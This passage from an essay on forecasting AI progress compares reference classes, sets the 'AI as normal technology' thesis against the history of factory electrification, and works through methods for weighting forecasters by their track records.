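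Whether an invention counts as a sudden jump depends on the measure used. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. Measured by American syphilis deaths, penicillin put progress less than ten years ahead of the previous trend.

The investigation included two trends in AI, and neither jumped ten years ahead of its earlier path. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in image recognition, where even AlexNet's winning result in 2012 was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend. Expert opinion about neural networks changed much more abruptly than the error rate did.

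These cases favour forecasters who extend trends, but several technologies changed pace after a breakthrough. The number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the invention of printing and every 43 years after it. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. METR's task lengths, which have been doubling faster since 2024, look more like a change of pace than a jump, and a forecaster who watches only for jumps would miss it.

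### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the growth of the world economy

The economist Robin Hanson used a much smaller reference class. By his estimates, the world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years after they took up farming, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth became about 250 times faster in the first shift and 67 times faster in the second. A third shift of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought this could happen within a century or so, most likely because of intelligent machines. He expected computer copies of human brains to come before other kinds of AI.

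In 2008 Hanson debated the matter with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. He argued that no single tribe or factory had taken over the world in the earlier shifts, because new methods spread through trade and imitation. He expected AI to spread the same way, with many firms improving it together.

Yudkowsky replied that farming and industry did not change the human brain, whereas AI would change the intelligence that does the inventing. He preferred to compare AI to human evolution and to a nuclear chain reaction. Human brains differ only modestly from those of other apes but have given humans control of the planet. A chain reaction dies out or explodes depending on a small difference in how many further reactions each one sets off. On this view, an AI that could improve its own design might overtake everyone else within weeks or less.

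Hanson and Yudkowsky each objected to the other's comparison. Hanson wanted ideas that people had already tested on many cases, and human intelligence evolved only once. Yudkowsky answered that base rates work when the same process produces all the cases, as when a teacher predicts how late students will hand in their essays, and that two shifts in economic growth don't meet that condition. Both objections seem fair, and each applies to both comparisons. Forecasters sometimes call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

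Yudkowsky rejected Hanson's reference class for being too unlike AI, but in 2021 he used one himself when he dismissed Cotra's model partly because earlier estimates based on biology had failed. He also gave a reason why such estimates should fail, which is a better argument than the list of failures.

Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a model by asking whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. In Hanson's model, the date of the Industrial Revolution is more or less inevitable, so a historian who thinks it depended on some accident, such as the success of one religious movement, has to reject the model. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, passes this test more easily, since it seems to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe.

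Events since 2008 have not settled the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. OpenAI and a mathematician at Anthropic were nearing a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem at the same time, which fits Hanson's picture of many competitors better than Yudkowsky's picture of a single runaway project. But AI has come from neural networks, not from the copied brains Hanson expected, and METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on AI that improves AI. The growth rate of the world economy has not changed.

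### Ways to test a class

A forecaster is less likely to choose a reference class that suits her conclusion if she writes down which cases belong to it, and what counts as success, before looking at how they turned out. It also helps to ask whether she would still use the class if it supported the opposite conclusion. Someone who cites fusion power as an ambitious goal that is never reached should be equally willing to count the Moon landing.

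The past cases a forecaster uses should also share a cause with the one she is forecasting. Many early AI programs worked on simplified problems but failed on realistic ones. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts based on a demonstration, as early forecasts of driverless cars were. It is a weaker reason to doubt forecasts that extrapolate from years of measurements, unless those measurements come from simplified tasks.

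These base rates also rest on few cases. AI Impacts found jumps in 12 of 38 trends, which would be compatible with a true share of about 19% to 47% if the trends were a random sample. Hanson has only two shifts, and one was almost four times as large as the other. Most of the fifteen failed predictions of human-level AI came from people in the same period who shared the same mistaken ideas, so they are weaker evidence than fifteen independent failures would be.

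When several reference classes pass these tests, averaging them is usually safer than picking one. For example, three of Davidson's first-year chances, 1/50, 1/170 and 1/300, give probabilities of 12.4%, 6.4% and 4.2% for general AI by 2036. A forecaster who picks one can report any of these probabilities. Their average is 7.7%, and leaving out any one of them keeps the average between 5.3% and 9.4%.

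The three figures need not be weighted equally. A first-year chance of 1/50 implied a 43% chance that general AI would still not exist in 2020, while 1/300 implied 82%, so the failure to build it counts more heavily against 1/50. Davidson adjusts his weights for this. The same adjustment lowers the average of these three figures from 7.7% to 6.8%, a change much smaller than the gap between the highest and lowest figures.

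## The comparison with electricity and computers

Averaging reference classes makes sense when no single class is clearly the right one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think one class is clearly right. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet and predicts that AI's largest effects on the economy and society will take decades.

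Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology, so they don't use the word to mean minor. They use it to reject the picture of AI as a separate species that will slip out of human control. They present slow change as their median outcome but attach no probabilities to it.

### From a method to a changed economy

Their argument depends on separating steps that people often treat as one when discussing AI progress. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give each step its own measure and source of delay.

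| Step | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation in products | A code editor with AI | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliability |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps | Surveys | The time people need to learn |
| Adaptation | Software made for one person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and habits |

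Nearly all the benchmark forecasts that AI has beaten since 2021 belong in the top row. A forecaster who underestimated AI progress on FrontierMath has learned little from that mistake about how long hospitals take to change their routines.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that slow adoption holds back invention. Developers have already used most of what a model can learn from the internet, so AI must now learn by doing, and mistakes in the real world can have serious consequences. Google's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improved through practice, but safety limited how much each new version could drive, and the process took more than two decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies the need for real-world practice as a key assumption behind slow timelines, and asks whether anyone can develop general AI entirely in the lab.

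### Why factories waited for the electric motor

The essay's best historical evidence comes from factories. In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel usually drove every machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole plant.

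Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with an electric motor in 1883. For years, most of them put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually they gave each machine its own. Only this arrangement, called unit drive, let them redesign the building. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be light and single-storey, with the machines arranged in the order of the work.

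| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause.

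They attribute the delay mainly to the old factories, which still worked and were not worth scrapping. Electricity also stayed fairly expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional power stations lowered its price. They also point to changes in the labor market. The First World War and later legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers began to choose workers more carefully and keep them longer, which suited the new plants. The forty-year delay was therefore partly an accident of American history, and forecasters shouldn't assume it applies to every technology.

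The economist Paul David (1990) had already applied the story to computers. In 1987 Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electric generators. He thought companies would have to reorganise how they handled information, as factories had reorganised their floors. American productivity boomed from 1997 to 2004, as Understanding AI recounts. This counts in favour of David's forecast from historical comparison, though it is hard to say how much of the boom came from computers. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) finds the same need for reorganisation in the age of steam, when workers had to move into factories.

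The wait seems to have become shorter. The surge that began in 1919 came 36 years after the first factory motor, and the boom of 1997 came about 25 years after Intel's first general-purpose chips in the early 1970s. If the next wait is shorter in the same proportion, it will last about 17 years. AI's surge would then begin in about 2040 if the wait started with ChatGPT, or about 2029 if it started with AlexNet. Two cases can't establish a trend, and the choice of starting point moves the date by about ten years.

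### Does AI face the same obstacles?

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project by several contributors to *AI 2027*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor drew their evidence from the most cautious users. That evidence includes a review of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether an offender will commit another crime. Most of these still rely on decades-old statistical methods. But individual doctors and lawyers began using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. The reply cites studies in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year.

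The clearest difference from electric motors is that a chatbot runs on the computer or phone its user already owns, so nobody has to scrap a working factory to try it. The AI Futures Project also expects the most eager adopters to set the pace, especially AI companies, which face little regulation and can use each new model in their research immediately.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025, in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that having access to a technology is different from using it. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for jobs such as typing up dictated notes. Only 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They also report that nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

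That last example supports both sides. Access clearly did not lead to use, but this was largely because people had to pick the right model from a menu. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches models automatically, use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. OpenAI could make that change through software, whereas factory owners had to physically replace their line shafts.

AI might also help with its own adoption. Electrification required a generation of architects and engineers who had learned by trial and error how to lay out an electric factory. Unlike a motor, an AI model can write the software that connects it to a company's records and suggest how to reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many obstacles lie outside the technology, so better models won't remove them. American air traffic control still depends on equipment from the middle of the last century, although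 the harm from the delay is obvious. Their reply is convincing for laws and public institutions, but less so for a private company whose main problem is fitting AI into its computer systems.

A 2025 MIT study suggests that this problem is real. Its often-quoted finding that 95% of companies' AI trials failed was for custom-built tools, according to Understanding AI. Trials of general models such as ChatGPT led to successful use 40% of the time. The tools that required the least reorganisation spread most easily, as early motors did when owners attached them to the old shafts.

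A deeper objection is that AI might do all of a person's thinking, which was never a prospect with electricity. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people moved to brain work when machines took over muscle work, and asks what will be left for them if machines take over brain work too. A company with a new tool has to retrain its staff and rearrange their jobs, which takes time. Much of that delay would disappear if the company could instead hire an AI that learns the job as a new employee would.

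### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 both sides signed a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave more or less like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

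This agreement limits what the history of electricity can prove. The comparison holds only while strong AGI doesn't exist, so using it as evidence that strong AGI is far away would be circular. To support that claim, Narayanan and Kapoor need their other argument, that AI must learn through slow contact with the real world. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades that driverless cars needed may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns. If future AI learns from fewer examples, the need for real-world contact will slow it less. AI's rapid progress in mathematics is little test of the argument, because mathematics needs little contact with the world.

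By then, the *AI 2027* team had pushed back their median dates for strong AGI by two to four years, to 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, but they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

Both camps predicted that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would not be able to "independently discover new science". If mathematics counts as science, the second prediction failed in less than a year. The camps disagreed about almost everything beyond 2030 but made the same mistake about 2026, so a forecaster who averaged their views would have made it too.

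Neither side has changed its basic position since. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed slowing AI research so that superintelligence arrives in 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), which implies that the group expects it sooner without a slowdown. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he still expects the effects of AI to take "decades, not months or years".

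Narayanan's emphasis has shifted a little, though. In 2025 he and Kapoor said they seldom discussed self-improving AI because they did not expect it to lead to superintelligence, but conceded in a footnote that it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improving AI, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers firmly rejected. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research seems to conflict with this, but both results could be right if most of the speed-up comes from coding and experiments and people still choose what to study.

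### Revenue, use and output

Most forecasts of AI use have turned out too low, whereas they should by now look too high if AI were spreading as slowly as electricity did.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (median, AI Digest survey) | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
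| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most LEAP forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effects on output and employment by late 2026 | No large ones (most forecasters) | No large ones |

The revenue rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Many of the AI Digest forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8 times. Epoch AI considered whether they had misread the question or started from an outdated figure, since the survey gave them $4.7 billion when the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Todd may have made the opposite mistake and overestimated growth when he forecast $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026.

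In a 2026 exchange on Second Thoughts, a reader argued that stories about companies struggling to use AI should count for little beside this growth. Revenue shows that customers want the product, but the history of electricity gives us reason not to infer more from it. American factories had about 15,000 horsepower of electric motors in 1889, or 0.3% of their total capacity. By 1899 they had up to 33 times as much, but productivity didn't surge for another twenty years. AI revenue has grown far faster than that, but from a similarly small base. The world economy produces more than $110 trillion a year, so $100 billion is less than 0.1% of it.

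Use at work also started small. Narayanan's slides cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI makes the work it helps with about 25% more productive. If the same is true of the 5.7% of tasks AI helped with at the end of 2025, the total gain is about 1.4%, or less than half a percentage point a year over the three years since ChatGPT appeared. A gain that small is hard to see in national statistics.

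Electric motors took more than 16 years to reach a 5% share of factory power, while AI was helping with 5.7% of work tasks after three years. The measures are not equivalent, because the motors had replaced steam engines, while AI can help with a task without replacing the worker. Still, early adoption has clearly been faster for AI.

The lack of large effects on output and jobs is much weaker evidence about who is right. Both camps expected AI to look like an ordinary technology at this stage, so by Bayes' rule the outcome should hardly change anyone's trust in either. The next few years will be more informative. If revenue kept growing 4.8-fold a year from July 2026, it would pass a tenth of world output in about three years, so before then either growth will slow sharply or AI will no longer resemble electricity.

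### Where forecasters place AI among technologies

The writer and forecaster Nate Silver devised a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at Level 7, "technology of the decade", and electricity is at Level 8, "technology of the century". Agriculture is at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel in the summer of 2025, and again in the spring of 2026, which level AI would reach by 2040. These are the average answers from people who took part both times:

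| Group | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters closed about half of the gap between themselves and the experts. In 2025 the largest group of superforecasters thought AI would most likely end up at the same level as credit cards. By 2026 the largest group chose electricity, as did 53% of the experts, up from 38%. Still, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

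The panel agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than its averages near 8 suggest, because the full answers are divided. In 2026 the experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching electricity's level by 2040 and a 35% chance of going higher (24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10), which leaves 30% for something smaller than electricity.

Choosing a level also means choosing a reference class. A panellist who answers "8" groups AI with electricity and may be tempted to borrow electricity's timetable too, although that timetable is too slow for the answer. The question asks about 2040, about 17 years after ChatGPT, and at a similar age electric motors drove less than 5% of American factory machinery. Someone who expects AI to reach Level 8 by 2040 agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the size of the change and expects it to come sooner than electricity's did.

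It is also unclear which technologies belong in the same category as electricity. David and Wright mention lists of general-purpose technologies that run from the waterwheel to the laser and even include the factory system, and worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand". An invention usually gets onto such a list after it has changed the economy, so the lists can't show how often promising inventions fail to do so.

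The scale ranks technologies by the size of their effects, not by their speed. Farming is a level above electricity but took thousands of years to spread around the world. A forecaster who moved AI from Level 8 to Level 9 and based the timetable on other Level 9 technologies would have to predict slower change, whereas most people who choose Level 9 expect faster change.

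## What the cases have in common, and how to turn records into weights

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what AI can do from how people use it, and this distinction sorts the best-known forecasts about AI fairly well.

| Forecasters | How far ahead | Capability or use | Progress they expected | Written down beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky and Papert on multilayer networks, 1969 | No date | Capability | Too slow | Yes, without a date or probability |
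| Moravec on computer speed, 1998 | Up to 30 years | Capability | About right | Yes, with a date |
| Ford, Lyft and Musk on driverless cars, 2015–2019 | 1–5 years | Both | Too fast | Yes, with dates |
| Hinton on radiologists, 2016 | 5–10 years | Use | Too fast | Said in public, with dates |
| AI researchers on 32 tasks, 2016 | 5.5 years | Capability | About right overall, too slow on language, too fast on robots | Yes, with probabilities |
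| Experts and superforecasters on four AI results, 2022 | 2–3 years | Capability | Too slow | Yes, with probabilities |
| AI researchers on a famous open problem, 2024 | 30 years | Capability | Far too slow | Yes, with probabilities |
| AI Digest's forecasters on benchmarks, 2025 | 1 year | Capability | Mostly about right | Yes, with numbers |
| The same forecasters on AI revenue | 1 year | Use | Too slow | Yes, with numbers |
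| Amodei on AI-written code, 2025 | 3–12 months | Use | Slightly too fast | Said in public, with dates |

People who expected AI to take over a whole job or service mostly expected it too soon, while people who forecast test scores and mathematical results mostly expected too little progress. Revenue is an exception, probably because AI can earn a lot of money by helping with part of a job. Accuracy also depended on how far ahead people were forecasting. The one-year benchmark forecasts were mostly close, but researchers who expected a famous problem to take 30 years saw it solved in 21 months.

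Counting the rows proves little, because people remember many of these forecasts for being strikingly right or wrong. The same after-the-fact selection makes Gwern's five believers in scaling look better than they should. To calculate a weight, a forecaster needs a record of at least two groups giving probabilities on the same questions in advance. Such records are rare, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is probably the best record available.

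### Weighting by the probability of what happened

Bayes' rule gives the simplest weights. The forecaster starts with a weight for each source, multiplies it by the probability the source gave to what happened, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If there are several independent outcomes, the forecaster multiplies by each probability in turn.

Assuming the four AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute reports from the XPT were independent, the experts gave the whole set about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Someone who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 would, after seeing the results, give the experts 65/66 of the weight, or 98.5%.

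At the other extreme, the four results together count as one typical result. The typical ratio between the two groups' probabilities is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8, which gives the experts 74%. In between, if the four results are worth *m* independent ones, the ratio is 65^(*m*/4). With an error correlation of 0.5, *m* is 1.6 and the experts get 84%.

The three benchmark results have a further weakness as evidence. Their probabilities seem to be for a score at least as high as the actual score, and nobody could choose that threshold until the score was known. The Olympiad question named its event in advance, and the experts gave that event 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If no AI had won gold, that result would have favored the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.977/0.914, or 1.07.

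A high weight also doesn't mean that a source is good. Bayes' rule compares the sources only with each other, so with enough evidence it gives nearly all the weight to the less wrong of two bad ones. The experts underestimated AI progress too, so a forecaster who relied on them almost entirely would still have been surprised.

The two groups nearly tied over all 38 resolved questions. A forecaster of AI benchmarks can reasonably ignore the questions about hydrogen and carbon capture, because the difference in subject was clear before anyone knew the answers. But for a forecast of how quickly hospitals will adopt AI, four test results are less obviously a better guide than the near-tie over all 38 questions.

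### Cooke's calibration questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a more demanding method at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. Governments and researchers have since used it for questions about nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. It works as follows:

1. Experts answer calibration questions, which *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* describes as closely related to the real questions but with answers that the organisers know or will soon learn.
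2. For each quantity, an expert gives a low figure, a middle figure and a high figure. The truth should fall below the low one 5% of the time, below the middle one 50% of the time and below the high one 95% of the time.
3. The organisers score each expert's statistical accuracy, which is the chance that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly through bad luck.
4. They multiply this by a score for informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. The product is the expert's weight, except that anyone whose accuracy is below a cutoff gets zero.

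The three figures divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If *p* stands for these expected shares, *s* for the actual shares and *q* for the number of questions, then

accuracy = the chance that χ² exceeds 2*q* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where χ² is a standard statistical quantity (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). Suppose that ten true values fall into one expert's intervals in the pattern 1, 4, 4, 1, and into another's in the pattern 3, 2, 2, 3. The first expert's accuracy is 0.83 and the second's is 0.002. Even if the second expert's ranges were half as wide, which roughly doubles informativeness, the first would get more than 200 times the weight.

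A small record is much weaker evidence. In Steinhardt's 2021 contest, two of the four results were above the Hypermind crowd's 90% ranges. The other two were inside the ranges, one above the crowd's forecast and one below. By the same formula, the crowd's accuracy is about 0.08, which statisticians would not usually treat as proof of poor calibration.

The first evidence for Cooke's method was weaker than it looked. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison in which the method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But the researchers measured success with the method's own formula, and on the same questions they had used to set the weights.

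In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) report a fairer test on 49 later studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen by luck about once in five million times. However, they still measured performance with Cooke's own score.

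They also measured how far the experts' middle estimates were from the truth. Pooling the experts' full probability ranges with equal weights gave a typical error about 32% smaller than averaging their middle estimates. Adding performance weights cut the remaining error by only about 12%, and the researchers seem to have set those weights using the same questions they tested them on.

One of their examples shows why pooling ranges helps so much. They asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533 because a few very high guesses pulled it up. The middle of the pooled distribution was close to 200.

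Critics doubt that a handful of questions can identify the best experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one possible split of the questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which 13 questions the organisers used.

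Cooke and his co-authors tested whether experts differ in skill or only in luck. They randomly exchanged answers among the members of each panel, which removes any lasting difference in skill, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the original differences were just luck, the real panel's average accuracy should beat 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did in 20. Skill therefore differs between experts, although ten or twenty questions show only roughly who has it. By the same test, luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

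Surveys of AI researchers don't meet the conditions for this method. Cooke and colleagues advise against mailing a questionnaire to a large group and hoping for replies, at least when the aim is to measure uncertainty. AI Impacts does roughly that by email and chooses people by where they have published. Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. AI Impacts could get closer to his method by letting respondents identify themselves and scoring their short-range answers once the outcomes are known.

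### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Research on economic and business forecasts seems to point the other way. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of work and concludes that a simple average often beats weights that should be better in theory. In one competition with 100,000 data series, a simple average of several methods came third on the yearly series.

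The usual explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the weights, and the estimates contain errors. Take two sources that are right on average, with independent errors that are typically *a* and *b* years. The best weight for the first is

*b*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

If the two sources' typical errors are 4 and 5 years, the best weight for the first source is 61%, and the combined forecast is typically off by 3.12 years. With equal weights it is off by 3.20 years, only about a month more. But if a short record makes the errors look like 3 and 6 years, the formula gives the first source 80%, and the combined forecast is typically off by 3.35 years, which is worse than with equal weights.

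*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) supports this explanation by showing that estimated weights are often further from the best weights than equal weights are. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a different explanation. It argues that errors in estimating the weights have almost no effect on the usual test of which combination is better, and that uncertainty in the underlying forecasting models can hide even large differences in the weights. Two sets of weights must therefore differ widely before their results differ meaningfully.

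Equal weights do much worse when one source is far less accurate than the other. If the sources' typical errors are 2 and 10 years, the best weights give an error of about 2 years and equal weights give 5.1. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) compared ways of combining answers from several AI models and also found that equal averaging was competitive when all the models were good but fragile when unreliable ones were added.

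This probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Cooke's results. Competing economic models often use similar data and make similar errors, while experts vary enormously. A standard test would reject the calibration of about three-quarters of the experts in his studies. Cooke (2026) adds in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that experts' errors include so many extreme values that the average may never converge, however many people answer.

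A forecaster with a short record can compromise by pulling the weights towards equality:

weight = (*m* × record's weight + *k* × equal weight) / (*m* + *k*)

Here *m* is again the number of independent results the record is worth, and *k* is the number of such results needed to count as much as the starting assumption of equality. Wang and colleagues describe several methods that work this way. Choosing *k* is a judgement, and 10 is only an example.

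| Treatment of the XPT's four AI results | Experts' weight |
|---|---|
| Four independent results | 98.5% |
| Error correlation of 0.5 | 84% |
| One piece of evidence | 74% |
| The first row's weight, pulled towards equality with *m* = 1.6 and *k* = 10 | 57% |

With a record equivalent to 40 independent results, the same formula would give the experts 89%. The XPT is a good reason to give experts somewhat more weight than superforecasters on AI benchmarks, but not to ignore the superforecasters.

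### Correcting a bias

Forecasters should correct a source that always errs in the same direction rather than give it a lower weight. Suppose one expert's dates are five years too late on average, give or take a year, while another's are right on average but typically off by four years. The first expert's average squared error is 5² + 1² = 26 and the second's is 16, so weights based on past accuracy would favour the second. But subtracting five years from the first expert's dates reduces her average squared error to 1, making her by far the better source.

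For long-range dates, adjusting by a factor usually makes more sense than adjusting by a fixed number of years. If events have consistently taken 60% as long as a group predicted, a forecaster can multiply the group's next predicted wait by 0.6. This keeps the group's knowledge of what will come first and changes only the pace.

The factor has to be stable, and AI researchers' record gives little sign that theirs is. Levermore tried shifting all the 2016 survey's dates earlier and later, and the forecasts scored worse either way, so on the whole they needed no correction. The same researchers underestimated language models and overestimated robots, so a factor taken from language tasks would have made their robot forecasts worse. For the famous open problem, the factor is 21 months divided by 30 years, or about 0.06. Applying it to the 18-year wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI)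 in the same survey would have predicted HLMI around the start of 2026.

Researchers also corrected themselves by bringing their HLMI date forward in both 2023 and 2024, so shifting the newest date by the error in the older ones would count the same correction twice. Adjusting company leaders' predictions is more likely to help, because their need to raise money gives them a lasting reason to promise too much. Todd's rule of thumb is to multiply their predicted waits by one to three, though this would have failed for driverless cars.

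### How a layperson can use a track record

All these methods assume that someone can tell which past forecasts were right. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of bias, and track records, which he thinks may be the best of the five.

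Goldman argues that laypeople can judge past answers even in a subject they can't judge themselves, because a question can be out of their reach at one time and easy at another. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would see an eclipse of the sun on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Laypeople can then check who gave the right answer in advance. The evidence is strongest when many answers were possible, since a lucky guess is then unlikely. Predicting a benchmark score to within a few points shows more skill than correctly predicting that it will rise.

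Many claims about AI become clear in this way. A reader who can't follow any of the Riemann proof can still learn that independent programs have checked it.

Goldman admits that laypeople can only occasionally find the records they need. A juror, for example, can't check how often each expert witness has been right. Readers of AI Impacts' surveys have the same problem, because the respondents are anonymous.

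AI forecasts add another difficulty, because the forecasters' records concern benchmarks and the dispute is about general AI, whereas an eclipse forecaster's record concerns other eclipses. It takes some expertise to judge whether skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting general AI. The evidence so far is discouraging, since Epoch AI found that people who expect high-level machine intelligence early and people who expect it late were about equally accurate in their forecasts for 2025.

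Goldman also explains why many experts may provide little more evidence than one. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. Her endorsement doubles the odds that it is true. If a colleague agrees with her 70% of the time whether she is right or wrong, his agreement adds nothing. If he agrees 80% of the time when she is right and 50% of the time when she is wrong, his agreement raises the odds by another factor of 1.6. The 1,580 AI researchers in the latest survey had read many of the same papers and tried the same chatbots, so their answers contain far less information than 1,580 independent judgements would.

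On bias, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by non-profits, but in only 5% of those funded by drug companies. A layperson can easily see that the head of an AI company has a similar interest in good news, but a bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot.

### Pooling a survey date and a trend date

A worked example shows how much the choice of weights matters. The survey date is 2042, the year by which the December 2024 AI Impacts survey gives a 50% chance of HLMI, as Portfolio reports. The trend date comes from doubling METR's 80% time horizon, which was 3.1 hours in May 2026, every 131 days until it reaches a working year of 2,000 hours. That takes 9.3 doublings and gives a date of autumn 2029. Adding five doublings to allow for the gap between test tasks and real work moves the trend date to 2031.

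The two dates are for slightly different events. METR's tasks are all software work, while HLMI includes plumbing and surgery, so 2031 is probably too early for HLMI. That date is close to the median of 2030 from the 2025 forecasting survey, which counted only cognitive tasks, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

The beef example is a reason to average probabilities instead of dates. For simplicity, let each source give HLMI the same chance in every year that it has not yet arrived. Counting from the end of 2026, the trend's even-odds point is 5 years away and the survey's is 16. If the trend's weight is *w*, the chance of HLMI within *t* years is

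*w* × (1 − 2^(−*t*/5)) + (1 − *w*) × (1 − 2^(−*t*/16))

| Weight on the trend | Weight on the survey | Year of even odds | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 2038 | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 2035 | 29% |
| 75% | 25% | 2033 | 36% |

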